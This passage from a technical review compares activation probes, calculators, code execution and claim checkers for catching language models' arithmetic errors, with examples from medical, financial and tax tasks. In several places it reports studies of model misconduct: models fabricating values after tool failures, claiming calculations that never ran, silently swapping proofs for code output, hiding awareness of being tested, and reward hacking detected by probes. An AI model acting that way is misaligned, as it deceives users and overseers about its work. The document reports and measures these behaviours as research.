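In most experiments on arithmetic, researchers know where to read the activations because the prompt ends with an equals sign or the model writes its steps in a fixed format. An ordinary reply may not mark which numbers were calculated. In the sentence "The 36 boxes come to £2,124, as shown on invoice 4471," the model has calculated 2,124 and copied 4471, but both appear as four-digit numbers in a sentence.

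Models sometimes calculate in text that contains no explicit sum, so a monitor that looks for arithmetic symbols or words such as "total" would miss some calculations. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, used one of its addition features to predict the year of a journal volume. A second classifier could try to recognise when the model is calculating, but it would also make mistakes. Otherwise, the detector has to run on every digit, which produces many more false alarms.

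The detector also has to read the right token. A model that writes one digit at a time may get the first digit right and the fourth wrong, so a detector trained only on first digits, as in the experiments on Gemma 2 2B, would miss the error. If the model works out the number in a long chain of thought, the error may occur hundreds of tokens before the final answer, and by then the model may be correctly copying a wrong number.

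### New versions of a model

A probe's weights apply to one model's activations. A model trained from scratch arranges its activations differently, so the old probe is useless even if the new model adds in much the same way. Fine-tuning changes a model less. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in the original training, which suggests that a detector might still work after a small update. However, the paper covers hidden behaviours such as backdoors, and arithmetic may be more sensitive to small changes.

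Retraining a probe takes little computation. Armstrong and colleagues needed only 50 labelled questions and less than five minutes on a consumer graphics card, and using 100 questions brought no improvement. But their questions came with wrong answers already supplied, whereas a detector for a model's own errors needs examples of those errors, and an accurate model makes few.

### How many alarms would be right

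Researchers usually test detectors on sets in which half the answers are wrong. In use, wrong answers are much rarer, and this changes what an alarm means. The share of alarms that are right is called precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Here $p$ is the share of answers that are wrong. The sensitivity $s$ is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, and $f$ is the share of correct answers that it flags. Specificity is $1-f$.

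If a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity checks 1,000 answers of which 500 are wrong, it flags 450 wrong answers and 50 correct ones, so 90% of the flagged answers are wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 are wrong, it flags 9 of those and 99 of the 990 correct answers, so only 9 of the 108 flagged answers, or about 8%, are wrong.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Precision with 90% sensitivity and specificity | Precision with 99% sensitivity and specificity |
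|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 10% | 50% | 92% |
| 1% | 8% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% |

A detector's false-alarm rate can't be much higher than the model's error rate if half its alarms are to be right. If the model gets one answer in 1,000 wrong, the detector can flag no more than about one correct answer in 1,000, and this limit gets harder to meet as the model improves.

Gemma 2 2B got about 1% of its three-digit additions wrong. If the best detector's 95.4% accuracy applied equally to right and wrong answers, about 17% of the answers it flagged on these sums would actually be wrong. The attribution-graph detector was set to catch 95% of the wrong steps in bracketed expressions, but it also flagged 48% of the right ones. Since only 1.2% of the steps were wrong, about 2.3% of the steps it flagged would actually be wrong.

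Precision also changes with the format of the problem, even for the same model and operation. Naganna and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B 2,520 multiplications with answers below 1,000. The model got 35% of them wrong when they were written as word problems, 25% as symbols and 3% as Python code. If a detector had 90% sensitivity and specificity in every format, 83% of its alarms would be correct on the word problems but only 22% on the code.

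Long numbers make false alarms more common because each digit is another chance for one. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of correct digits, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it flags at least one digit of a correct ten-digit answer is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$$

so about 18% of correct answers would set off an alarm. To bring that down to 1%, the false-alarm rate per digit would have to be about 0.1%. The mistakes probably aren't independent, since an answer with one doubtful carry may have others. If they cluster, the detector flags fewer correct answers, though never less than 2% of them. Running the same detector on every digit of a document would give an average of four false alarms per 200 correct digits.

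A detector with low precision can still save work. In the example with 10 wrong answers in 1,000, somebody who rechecked only the 108 flagged answers would find 9 of the 10 errors with about a ninth of the work. A person would have to go through 99 correct answers to find those 9 errors, which soon becomes tedious. A program could recheck the flagged answers in a fraction of a second, but it could recheck all 1,000 almost as easily and find the tenth error too.

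### Using an alarm to call a calculator

When the detector flags an answer, asking the model to try again fixes few errors, and replacing a digit with one read from the activations sometimes changes a correct digit to a wrong one. A calculator avoids both problems as long as it receives the right numbers and operation.

The objection about false alarms is weaker if an alarm only triggers a calculator, because a false alarm then adds a little time and leaves the correct answer unchanged. The detector can also work before the model has written anything, by using the activations at the end of the question to predict whether the model is likely to fail. A probe that only recognises hard sums is enough for this purpose, because the detector doesn't have to establish whether the model has made an error.

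Several systems already use activations in this way. *Structured but Silent* (2026) cites two from 2025, MeCo and Chain-of-Tools. Cheng, Fan and colleagues tested the idea in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), using 4,000 arithmetic problems that ranged from one-step additions to multi-digit multiplications and long expressions. They had four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters try each problem ten times without tools. If a model failed a problem at least once, they counted the calculator as necessary for that model on that problem.

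The models could then choose when to use a calculator, and they made the wrong choice on 26.5% to 54.0% of the problems. Llama 3.2 3B mostly called it too rarely, skipping it on about 75% of the problems where it was necessary. Qwen3-8B called it too often, using it on about 45% of the problems where it was unnecessary.

A linear probe often correctly predicted whether the calculator was necessary, even when the model made the wrong choice about using it. When Cheng and colleagues used the probe's predictions to force or block calculator calls, the rate of wrong choices on new problems fell from 41.6% to 9.4% in Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% in Llama 3.1 8B.

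These figures weight unnecessary and missing calculator calls equally. Qwen3-8B didn't need the calculator on about 86% of the problems, so always calling it would give an error rate of 86%, far worse than the probe's, even though it would never leave a hard sum to the model. The combined rate also doesn't show whether the probe reduced missing calls, which are the errors that let wrong numbers through and had been only 3.5% of the total for this model.

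Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, report both accuracy and the number of tool calls. Their benchmark covers factual knowledge, procedures with many steps, and calculations ranging from 235 × 48 to arithmetic with trillions. They studied six models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, training a probe for each on 900 tasks and testing it on 2,250 others. The probes predicted whether a model would fail without a tool with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

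The system then started the model's reply with a sentence saying that it did or did not need a tool, such as "I need to use a tool for this question", and let the model continue. This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. Asking the models to think first about whether they needed a tool was less reliable. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it often wrote that it would call a tool without producing a valid call.

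Base rates affect probes for tool use too. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a probe on GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, identified 760 of 1,027 steps that needed a tool and raised false alarms on 225 of 966 that didn't. On this nearly balanced set, 77% of its alarms were right. If only 1% of steps had needed a tool, about 3% of its alarms would have been right.

The usefulness of such a probe depends mainly on how much the tool costs. Avoiding 38% of calls to a paid search service saves money and time, but a calculator costs almost nothing to run. The difficulty of a bare sum is also easy to judge from outside the model. Cheng and colleagues suggest that their probes worked better on arithmetic than on factual questions because longer expressions tend to be harder. A rule that counted digits and operations might therefore make many of the same decisions as the probe without access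 to the model.

### Access to activations and monitors in production

Anyone who runs an open model can read its activations, but customers of a commercial model usually receive only its text, sometimes with token probabilities. A hospital or bank that uses a commercial model can't attach its own probe and would have to rely on one that the developer runs. It would also need evidence that the developer had tested the probe on the kind of calculations the hospital or bank does.

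Developers have begun to monitor activations, but the monitors they describe look for misconduct. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. When a model does arithmetic without written steps, there are fewer intermediate results to check by recomputing.

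*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of Anthropic's newer tools, which translates activations into text. One model turns an activation vector into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed signs that the model was treating some situations as tests without saying so in its output. Anthropic has also released versions for open models.

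Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The audit also provides little evidence about their value for arithmetic, since a description of a model adding two prices can be correct and still leave out a wrong carry.

Other organisations have similar aims. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that the company's probes can detect in real time when a model is cheating to get a high score. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) *Technical primer* (2026) does include mistakes among the things that monitoring should detect, but it warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

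A program can calculate the right answer to a sum with known operands, so an unreliable detector of arithmetic errors is harder to justify than an unreliable monitor for misconduct. No program can calculate whether a model is hiding something, so a monitor for that can be worth running even if it is unreliable.

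## Checking numbers with calculators, code and proofs

External verification means recomputing or proving a result with a program outside the network. The program needs neither the model's activations nor examples of its errors, so it works on any model that produces text.

### What each kind of check guarantees

A model with a calculator tool can work out how much a company's revenue grew from 381.6 million to 428.9 million by writing a request such as "428.9 / 381.6". The surrounding software evaluates the expression and adds the result to the text. The result is correct for that expression, to the precision of the calculator's arithmetic, but the model may have written the wrong expression or may copy the result incorrectly.

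The model can also write a short program for the software to run. The program might read both figures from a spreadsheet, compute the growth and print it, so the model doesn't have to copy any numbers between steps. Running the program guarantees only that the output is what the code computes, and a program that reads the wrong column will usually run without an error message.

Both methods became established in the early 2020s. Toolformer, a 2023 system, taught a language model to call tools by having it add calls to its own training text. According to *IGC*, calls stayed in the text if their results made the surrounding text easier to predict. Program-aided language models write their reasoning as code, and an interpreter does the arithmetic.

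A claim checker is a separate program that works on finished text, whether or not the model used a tool. It finds a numerical claim, extracts the numbers, does the calculation the claim implies and compares the result with the claim. A claim that passes must agree with the extracted numbers, but the checker can miss claims or extract the wrong numbers.

Some answers are easier to check than to compute. To check that 3 is a root of x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6, a program only has to substitute 3 for x and see whether the result is 0. Mohsenvand used this method in an algebra system and tested it with 200 wrong roots, all of which the system rejected. Substitution can't show whether the system has found every root. To check an expanded expression, the system by default tries only x = 1, which can miss errors that cancel. For example, the correct expansion of (x+2)², x² + 4x + 4, and the incorrect x²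 + 5x + 3 both equal 9 at x = 1.

To use a proof checker, someone states a claim as a theorem and writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean. The checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. An accepted proof guarantees that the theorem is true as stated, but the theorem may not express what the user wanted to know.

For a single calculation, a proof gives little more assurance than a program that uses exact fractions. Proofs are more useful for claims about infinitely many cases. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, so a program that tested only those 40 values would find no exception. But n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Models sometimes offer this kind of test in place of a proof. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that stronger models such as GPT-5 replaced derivations with code output without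 any indication in the text.

### Checking a claim about revenue

A company report written by a model might state that "revenue rose 12.4% from 381.6 to 428.9 million". A claim checker first extracts the earlier figure, the later figure, their unit, the percentage and the direction of the change. It then builds the expression

$$100 \times \left(\frac{428.9}{381.6} - 1\right)$$

and evaluates it. 428.9/381.6 is 1.12395, so revenue rose by 12.395%. The report gives the percentage to one decimal place, so a correctly rounded figure can differ from the exact one by up to 0.05 percentage points. The difference here is about 0.005, and the claim passes.

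The table shows how the same check treats some variations.

| Claim | Recomputed change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rose 12.4% from 381.6 to 428.9 million | +12.395% | Passes |
| Rose 14.2% from 381.6 to 428.9 million (digits swapped) | +12.395% | Fails |
| Rose 11.0% from 381.6 to 428.9 million (increase divided by the later figure) | +12.395% | Fails |
| Rose 12.4% from 428.9 to 381.6 million (figures reversed) | −11.0% | Fails |
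| Rose 16.6% from 367.8 to 428.9 million (earlier figure from the wrong year) | +16.6% | Passes |
| Rose 12.4% from 3.8 to 4.3 million | +13.2% | Fails |

The claim with the wrong year passes because its error is in the set-up. To catch it, the checker would have to compare 367.8 with the company's accounts.

The last claim fails the check but may be correct. A company that reports 3.8 million may have earned between 3.75 and 3.85 million, and 4.3 million may mean between 4.25 and 4.35 million, so the true growth could be between 10.4% and 16.0%. A better checker would calculate this range and flag only claims outside it, although it would then accept a wrong figure such as 15%. Rounding makes almost no difference to the original claim, because the possible range is 12.37% to 12.42% and every value in it rounds to 12.4%.

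A checker also depends on its reference values. For *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) wrote a program to check answers about the weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. The benchmark's own reference solutions contradicted the question in 360 of 945 tasks. Using them would have lowered the models' measured accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%, so Gurram's program worked out the required tool calls from the question instead.

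The program and a majority of three human annotators disagreed on 18 of 85 answers. When Gurram compared those 18 with what the tools should have returned, the program was right in 16 cases, and the other two were ambiguous. The annotators had seen only a description of each task, not the correct values, so this doesn't show that people check poorly when they have that information.

### When the model does not call the tool

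A calculator can't help if the model doesn't use it. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 tasks that required a tool, in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The share of tasks in which a model failed to make a valid tool call ranged from 11.8% for Grok-4.3 to 28.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. The tools in these tasks supplied facts, so the failure rates may not apply to calculators.

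Cheng and colleagues measured how often small models skipped the calculator on arithmetic problems where it was necessary. Qwen3-8B skipped it on 24% of these problems, even though it tended to overuse the calculator. Qwen3-4B skipped it on 70% and Llama 3.1 8B on 74%. Not all of these skipped calls led to wrong answers, because a problem counted as needing the calculator if the model failed it even once in ten attempts.

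Larger models also skip useful calculator calls. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) tested models on GSM-Hard, a version of the GSM8K word problems with larger numbers, and found that GPT-5.5 often left out calls that would have helped. The model also sometimes used the calculator after reporting that it was unnecessary, so its reports of when it needs one are unreliable.

Small changes to the instructions can affect whether a model calls a tool. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) describes an arithmetic experiment with Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models. The Gemma-3 model being trained never called the calculator under the instructions written for Qwen3, so the researchers had to replace the last line of the instructions.

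Training can also make a model use a calculator more reliably. Mohsenvand fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B to send calculations to an exact arithmetic system called the sheet. The original model, with four examples in its prompt, used the sheet for 80.9% of the problems that needed it, and the fine-tuned model used it for 98.9%. A developer can instead have the software run a claim checker on every answer, so that the check doesn't depend on the model calling it.

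### When the expression is wrong

If a model wrongly divides the increase in revenue by the later figure, a calculator will return 11.0% without an error message. In Mohsenvand's tests, the fine-tuned model wrote the correct calculation for 98.3% of expressions embedded in prose, 96.7% of equations and 92.8% of word problems. For the other 7% or so of word problems, the model would write either no calculation or the wrong one, which the calculator would solve exactly. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote the correct calculation for only 78.9% of the word problems.

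Mohsenvand also proved a limit on the total risk when a system makes several calculations and combines the results:

$$P(\text{wrong answer}) \le P(\text{calculator wrong}) + P(\text{inputs wrong}) + P(\text{results combined wrongly})$$

An exact calculator reduces the first term to zero but leaves the other two unchanged, so calculating more precisely can't improve the answer further.

A wrong input can easily go unnoticed. Gurram changed one value in a model's first tool call to another valid one, such as Manchester instead of London, and compared the result with a normal run of the same task. Over 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. It rose by 44.7 percentage points in pairs where the altered run made at least one call and none of its calls failed validation. When three language models graded the same answers, the overall rise was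 only 2.5 points, because they compared the answers with task descriptions that didn't contain the correct values.

The experiment measures the damage from a wrong input, but not how often models write one. The software changed the input after the model had written its call, so the model could detect the change only from the result.

### When the model ignores the result

Even when the tool returns the right number, the model may not use it. In Soni's tests, Llama 3.1 8B failed to use the result in 30.4% of tasks and Llama 3.1 70B in 11.2%. The rates for the other 17 models ranged from 0.7% to 5.5%. Soni chose results that contradicted what a model was likely to have memorized, which probably made this error more common than it would be with a calculator.

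*When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with code in open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters that had learned to use Python in mathematics. In 40–60% of the wrong answers, the model's reasoning disagreed with the output of its code, and in more than half of these conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. In one example, the code correctly gave 17, but the model had worked out 18 and wrote that instead. In every combination of four models and four datasets, at least 15% of errors came from the model overriding a correct result.

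The best policy isn't always to trust the tool, since code that contains the wrong formula will give a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues tried to separate the two cases by measuring the model's confidence in the code it had written. For each of the $n$ tokens in the code, they took the highest probability the model gave to any token at that position, $p_i$, and calculated the geometric mean:

$$C = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

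A few uncertain tokens lower this score more than they would lower an ordinary average. If the score was above a threshold, the system prompted the model to accept the result. Otherwise, it prompted the model to reconsider its reasoning and its code. Average accuracy on mathematics problems rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

A model may also call a tool correctly but misread or misround its output, as in cases listed in *Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces* (2025). A claim checker could catch such errors by comparing the number in the answer with the tool's output.

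### When the model invents a result

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested what Gemini 2.5 Flash writes when a tool fails. They forced the model to call a tool for a fact it had no other way to get, such as an account balance, and made sure the tool never returned a usable value. In 14.1% of 688 requests, the model gave a value anyway or gave a false reason for not giving one.

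When the tool failed, the model misrepresented what had happened 45.3% of the time if the tool reported success with a blank value, but never if it returned an error. A calculator would create a similar situation if it responded to a division by zero with an empty result and the status "ok". Developers can reduce this risk by making tools report every failure as an error.

Sethi and colleagues cut the rate from 14.1% to 0.87% by adding an instruction to the prompt to begin each answer with a line stating whether the tool had returned a usable value. Software can read this line and withhold any answer marked as failed.

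A model can also report a result when no tool has run. Gurram found this in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. Much of this happened because, when a model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same text, the software around it accepted the answer and never ran the tool. Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely ran any tools, yet a simple text comparison scored 63.4% of its answers as correct. Gurram's checker accepted only 5.6% of the same answers.

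A model can write "I ran the calculation and got 12.4%" without having run it, and users can't tell from the answer alone. The software that runs the model's tools records each use, so a developer could have it reject any answer that reports a calculation missing from that record.

### Floating-point numbers and rounding rules

Calculators and programming languages don't always give exact results. Most store decimals as binary floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so a checker that required the result to equal 0.3 exactly would wrongly report an error.

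The standard 64-bit floating-point format can represent every whole number only up to 9,007,199,254,740,992. Adding 1 to that number in this format leaves it unchanged. A product of two nine-digit numbers can have 18 digits, so a calculator that uses this format may get the last few wrong. Python's integers have no such limit, and many languages offer exact decimals, which are safer for money.

Tools also round differently. Python rounds 2.5 to 2 and a spreadsheet normally rounds it to 3, because Python rounds halves to the nearest even number. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by telling models to give three decimal places and round halves up. A checker for invoices or tax returns would need the rule that applies to the document, including whether to round each line or only the total.

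### The same models with and without tools

Tools can make a very large difference on bare arithmetic. In *OccamLLM*, Dugan, Jimenez Beneto and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o with and without code execution, and Llama 3 8B with and without a calculator built into the system. The four basic operations and the square roots in the table used seven-digit numbers, and the average also covers exponentials, logarithms, sines and cosines.

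| Operation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with code | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with built-in calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95.7% | 100% | 44.9% | 100% |
| Subtraction | 85.6% | 99.5% | 34.4% | 100% |
| Multiplication | 0% | 99.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Division | 38.6% | 100% | 35.3% | 100% |
| Square root | 18.6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Average of nine operations | 39.5% | 99.8% | 14.0% | 100% |

These models date from 2024. Leading models can now do such multiplications by writing out the steps, so for them a tool mainly saves time and removes the remaining uncertainty. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that reasoning models used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. With code, GPT-4o used an average of about 54 tokens per problem in the table.

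Tools help less with word problems and can make accuracy worse. On word problems with easy arithmetic, GPT-4o did no better with code than without it, and often did worse. In *To Call or Not to Call*, a calculator helped every model with some GSM-Hard problems, but Llama 3.2 gained only 10 correct answers and lost 219. Llama 3.2 generally used the calculator well on plain multiplication, so the trouble came from combining it with reasoning.

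Mohsenvand saw a similar effect in Qwen3.5-0.8B. Adding instructions for the sheet to the prompt lowered the original model's accuracy on GSM8K by 34 to 37 percentage points. Fine-tuning avoided most of that loss, but the fine-tuned model still solved only 49.1% of 1,069 new problems, compared with 54.9% for the original model without the sheet. It did worse whether or not it used the sheet, so part of the loss must come from the fine-tuning rather than the tool. These are small models, and larger ones may handle the extra instructions better.

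### Calculators inside the network

Some researchers have tried to avoid the extra text and delay of a tool call by connecting an exact calculator to the model's activations. *IGC* describes one, the Integrated Gated Calculator, which sits after layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B. At the end of the user's message, a trained component reads the operation and each digit of the operands from the activations. An ordinary calculation then runs on the same chip as the model. A second trained component writes the result back into the activations at later tokens, using gates that can close when the text needs no arithmetic.

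The calculation step works with definite digits, so the usual training method can't pass corrections back through it. The researchers therefore trained the component that reads the digits separately, on problems with known operands, and left the model's original parameters unchanged.

On a benchmark with numbers of up to five digits, the modified model got 99% of problems right. A version fine-tuned on the same data without the calculator got 70% of all problems right, but only 22% of the multiplication problems. Because the calculation is exact, the modified model's remaining errors come from reading the problem or writing the answer.

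The design handles numbers only up to a fixed length, ten digits in these tests, and performs one operation per problem. The researchers had not tested it on word problems, which may be difficult because the component reads the activations after layer 1, before the model has done most of its processing of the text's meaning.

OccamLLM, whose results are in the last column of the table, uses the activations of every layer of Llama 3 8B to choose an operation for a calculator. A simple program gives the calculator the most recent numbers in the text. At each token, a trained switch then selects either the calculator's result or the model's own next token. The system got all 9,000 test problems right and produced each answer in one forward pass.

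The basic version of OccamLLM can't evaluate an expression with more than one operation, such as 3 + 5 + 7. It would have to split the revenue calculation into a division, a subtraction and a multiplication. Dugan and colleagues also built a version that handles up to three operations at once. It answered 99.9% of one-step problems and 96.1% of three-step problems correctly. On GSM8K, the switch sometimes turned on the calculator when it shouldn't have, which lowered accuracy. Llama also sometimes added extra digits to a correct result, until the researchers made the system insert a blank line after each result.

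A built-in calculator is faster than a tool call and avoids the risk of running model-written code. But a tool call leaves a written expression that anyone can check, while a built-in calculator chooses the operation from the model's activations. To keep the same evidence, a developer would have to record the operands and operation separately. Each new model would also need newly trained components, as it would with probes.

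Another approach changes how the model reads numbers. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* proposes BitTokens, which represent each number as a single token based on its 64-bit floating-point form. Small models trained with BitTokens learned to do basic arithmetic almost perfectly. But the network still does the calculation itself, so its answers are not guaranteed to be correct.

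Mohsenvand's *Sketchpad* does provide a guarantee, although a neural network computes every digit. The system draws the numbers on a grid and shows Qwen3.5-0.8B three cells at a time. For addition, the cells hold a carry and one digit from each number. The carry can be blank or 1, and each digit can be blank or 0 to 9, so there are 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible views. A conventional program writes down the model's output and moves to the next column. All the operations together need 2,446 views, and the fine-tuned model gets every one right.

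Mohsenvand proved in Lean that a model that is correct on all the views is correct on numbers of any length, if the surrounding program works properly. The proof assumes that the model receives only the current view. If it also had access to its earlier steps, as in ordinary chain of thought, it could pass any finite set of tests and still fail on a longer problem.

The Lean proof doesn't cover the program that lays out the numbers and moves between columns, or the step that turns a word problem into a calculation. The guarantee also applies only to the device where the views were checked, because different hardware can slightly change the model's scores. On a laptop, the full check took 3.5 minutes. A typical addition or subtraction of numbers with up to 20 digits took 2 seconds, while an ordinary program can do the same calculation exactly in a tiny fraction of that time.

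## Comparing internal and external checks where wrong numbers do harm

An exact calculator eliminates arithmetic errors, so its value to a hospital, an investor or a tax adviser depends on how many of their wrong numbers come from those errors. Most studies find that when language models can run code, arithmetic causes few of their wrong numbers, which usually come from set-up errors such as a wrong input, formula or rule.

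### Medical calculations

Each MedCalc-Bench problem requires a figure that clinicians usually get from an online calculator, such as an estimate of kidney function. Wang and colleagues sorted Llama 3.1 8B's errors on these problems and tested how much code helps. When the model wrote Python and a computer ran it, arithmetic errors fell from 426 to 91. Formula errors rose slightly, from 757 to 776, and wrong values taken from the patient notes rose from 301 to 416. Giving the model a looked-up formula, without code, cut formula errors to 211 but left 318 arithmetic errors.

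In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) divided medical calculations between two models. GPT-5.5 wrote a program for each of 55 medical calculators, using published rules, and repaired it if it failed on any of eight examples. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B then read each patient's notes and filled in the program's inputs. This system got 86.7% of 1,100 cases right, compared with 69.5% for a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B that produced the answer itself.

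Of the 146 wrong answers, 80 had at least one wrong input. The other 66 had the right inputs but a faulty program, or a result that broke a rule about rounding, dates or format. In one of these cases, the system had to convert 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone into an equivalent dose of dexamethasone, another steroid. The program searched the drug's name for "cortisone", found it inside "hydrocortisone", and used the conversion for cortisone instead. It returned 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. Rerunning the program would give the same result, so only a separately written program or a check against the published conversion table would catch the error.

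Arithmetic errors still matter when models work without code. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) reports that models often got powers and logarithms of decimals slightly wrong, enough to fall outside the benchmark's 5% margin. Models also used values from the wrong hospital visit or an old version of a formula. Supplying the formulas almost eliminated the formula errors, but GLM-4.6V still gave 198 wrong answers, mostly because of wrong inputs and imprecise arithmetic.

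### Financial figures

*FinDeepIndicator* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task, on questions such as what IBM's lowest ratio of liabilities to assets was from 2019 to 2021. The agents could search the web and run Python, and the best one answered about 40% of the questions correctly. The researchers recorded the first error in 100 failures each from Qwen3.6-Max, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. In half of the failures, the first error was retrieving a wrong figure. In others, it was missing data (19.8%), the wrong period (10.2%) or a faulty unit conversion (7.6%).

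This count excludes calculation errors that followed a wrong input, so the agents may have miscalculated more often than it shows. But when the researchers supplied the formula and the data, accuracy generally rose above 80% for indicators based on company accounts or economic statistics. It stayed lower for indicators based on price histories, which require longer sequences of operations.

Sometimes the whole source is wrong. In an example from *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026), a model analysing Amadeus IT Group, a Spanish travel technology company, used the accounts of Amadeus Fire AG, a German staffing company. Every ratio it took from those accounts could be calculated correctly and still describe the wrong company.

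Studies differ on what share of errors come from calculation. *FinMMDocR* (2025), a benchmark of questions about financial documents, attributes 5 of 100 sampled errors to calculation. *FinMMR* (2025) attributes 32 of 100 to it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote code to answer financial questions that included images. *FinMMR*'s calculation category also includes lost precision and invented numbers. The table groups the causes of error from the studies that give a full breakdown.

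| Task and model | Sample | Calculation or rounding | Wrong, missing or misread inputs | Wrong formula, rule or program | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical calculations, Llama 3.1 8B with code | 2,322 errors | 5% | 58% | 37% | Wang and colleagues |
| Medical calculations, GPT-5.5 programs with Qwen3-8B | 146 wrong answers | Not counted separately | 55% | 45% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Financial indicators, three agents with code | 300 wrong answers | 2.7% | 87.7% | 8.6% | Yang and colleagues |
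| Financial questions with images, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with code | 100 wrong answers | 32% | 30% | 38% | *FinMMR* |

An error that a benchmark labels as a calculation error may involve no arithmetic. One task in the FinReason Cup 2026 competition used company filings. In each case, a system had to give a figure as the company reported it, then the figure implied by the filing's own accounting relationships. If only the second figure was wrong, the judge recorded a calculation error.

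Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic*, notes that one of the three rules behind the task flags negative values for items that should never be negative. In those cases, the second figure is the first with its sign reversed. At least 23 of the 25 calculation errors by the two joint winners occurred in these cases. For each of those errors, either the judge had accepted a wrong reported figure or the system had applied the wrong rule. The argument assumes that the sign reversal holds in the unpublished test answers, as it did in all 110 practice cases for that rule.

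### Tax returns

Tax benchmarks give a less clear breakdown. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave models all the data for 51 fairly simple US federal returns and had them complete the main form. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32.4% of returns exactly right and 52.0% right to within $5 on every line.

Much of that gap comes from one rule. For taxable income below $100,000, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) requires people to look up their tax in a table, where most bands are $50 wide. Models often apply the percentage rates directly. For a head of household with a taxable income of $26,000, Claude Opus 4 calculated

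$$16{,}550 \times 0.10 + 9{,}450 \times 0.12 = 2{,}789$$

The arithmetic is correct, but the figure is wrong because the table gives $2,792, which is the tax on $26,025, the middle of the band. Checking the arithmetic with a calculator would not catch this error.

Bock and colleagues call the other main cause calculation errors, but their chief example begins with a wrong poverty-line figure and mislabelled lines on a form, which are set-up errors in the sense used here.

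micro1's *Realm*, a company's own benchmark, tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026. The models passed about 50% of checks on values copied from a document, 40% of checks on intermediate calculations and 23% of checks on final figures. micro1 concludes that the bottleneck is computation. But if each copied value has a 50% chance of being right, a total that depends on three of them will be right only about 12.5% of the time, even with perfect arithmetic. The low score for final figures could therefore come largely from wrong inputs.

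Newer models do much better, and their remaining errors seem to involve particular tax rules. DAPLab's *TaxLab* tests nine models on 55 invented returns for the 2025 tax year. Claude Opus 5.5 got every checked field right in 64.0% of cases, and Fable 5.1 got the final outcome right in 81.8%. Opus's error rate for the medical and dental deduction was 5.2 times its average. Simple arithmetic slips would probably be spread more evenly. Access to IRS documents raised GPT-6 Astra's share of fully correct returns by 7.3 percentage points. Models also have trouble with rules in other fields. In *RuleTrek* (2026), which covers tax and five other domains, the best of 11 models scored 62.5% at identifying which rules apply.

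### One dose and three faults

Suppose a doctor orders 0.15 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight for a patient who weighs 72.5 kg. The vial contains 4 mg per mL. The correct dose and volume are

$$0.15 \times 72.5 = 10.875 \text{ mg}, \qquad \frac{10.875}{4} \approx 2.72 \text{ mL}$$

Suppose also that the hospital's software accepts doses from 0.10 to 0.20 mg per kg, up to a maximum of 20 mg.

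In the first fault, the model multiplies wrongly and writes 11.875 mg, or 2.97 mL, which would give the patient 9% too much. An internal detector might flag the second digit as the model writes it, although most of the evidence for such detectors comes from addition. A program that recomputes 0.15 × 72.5 will catch the error.

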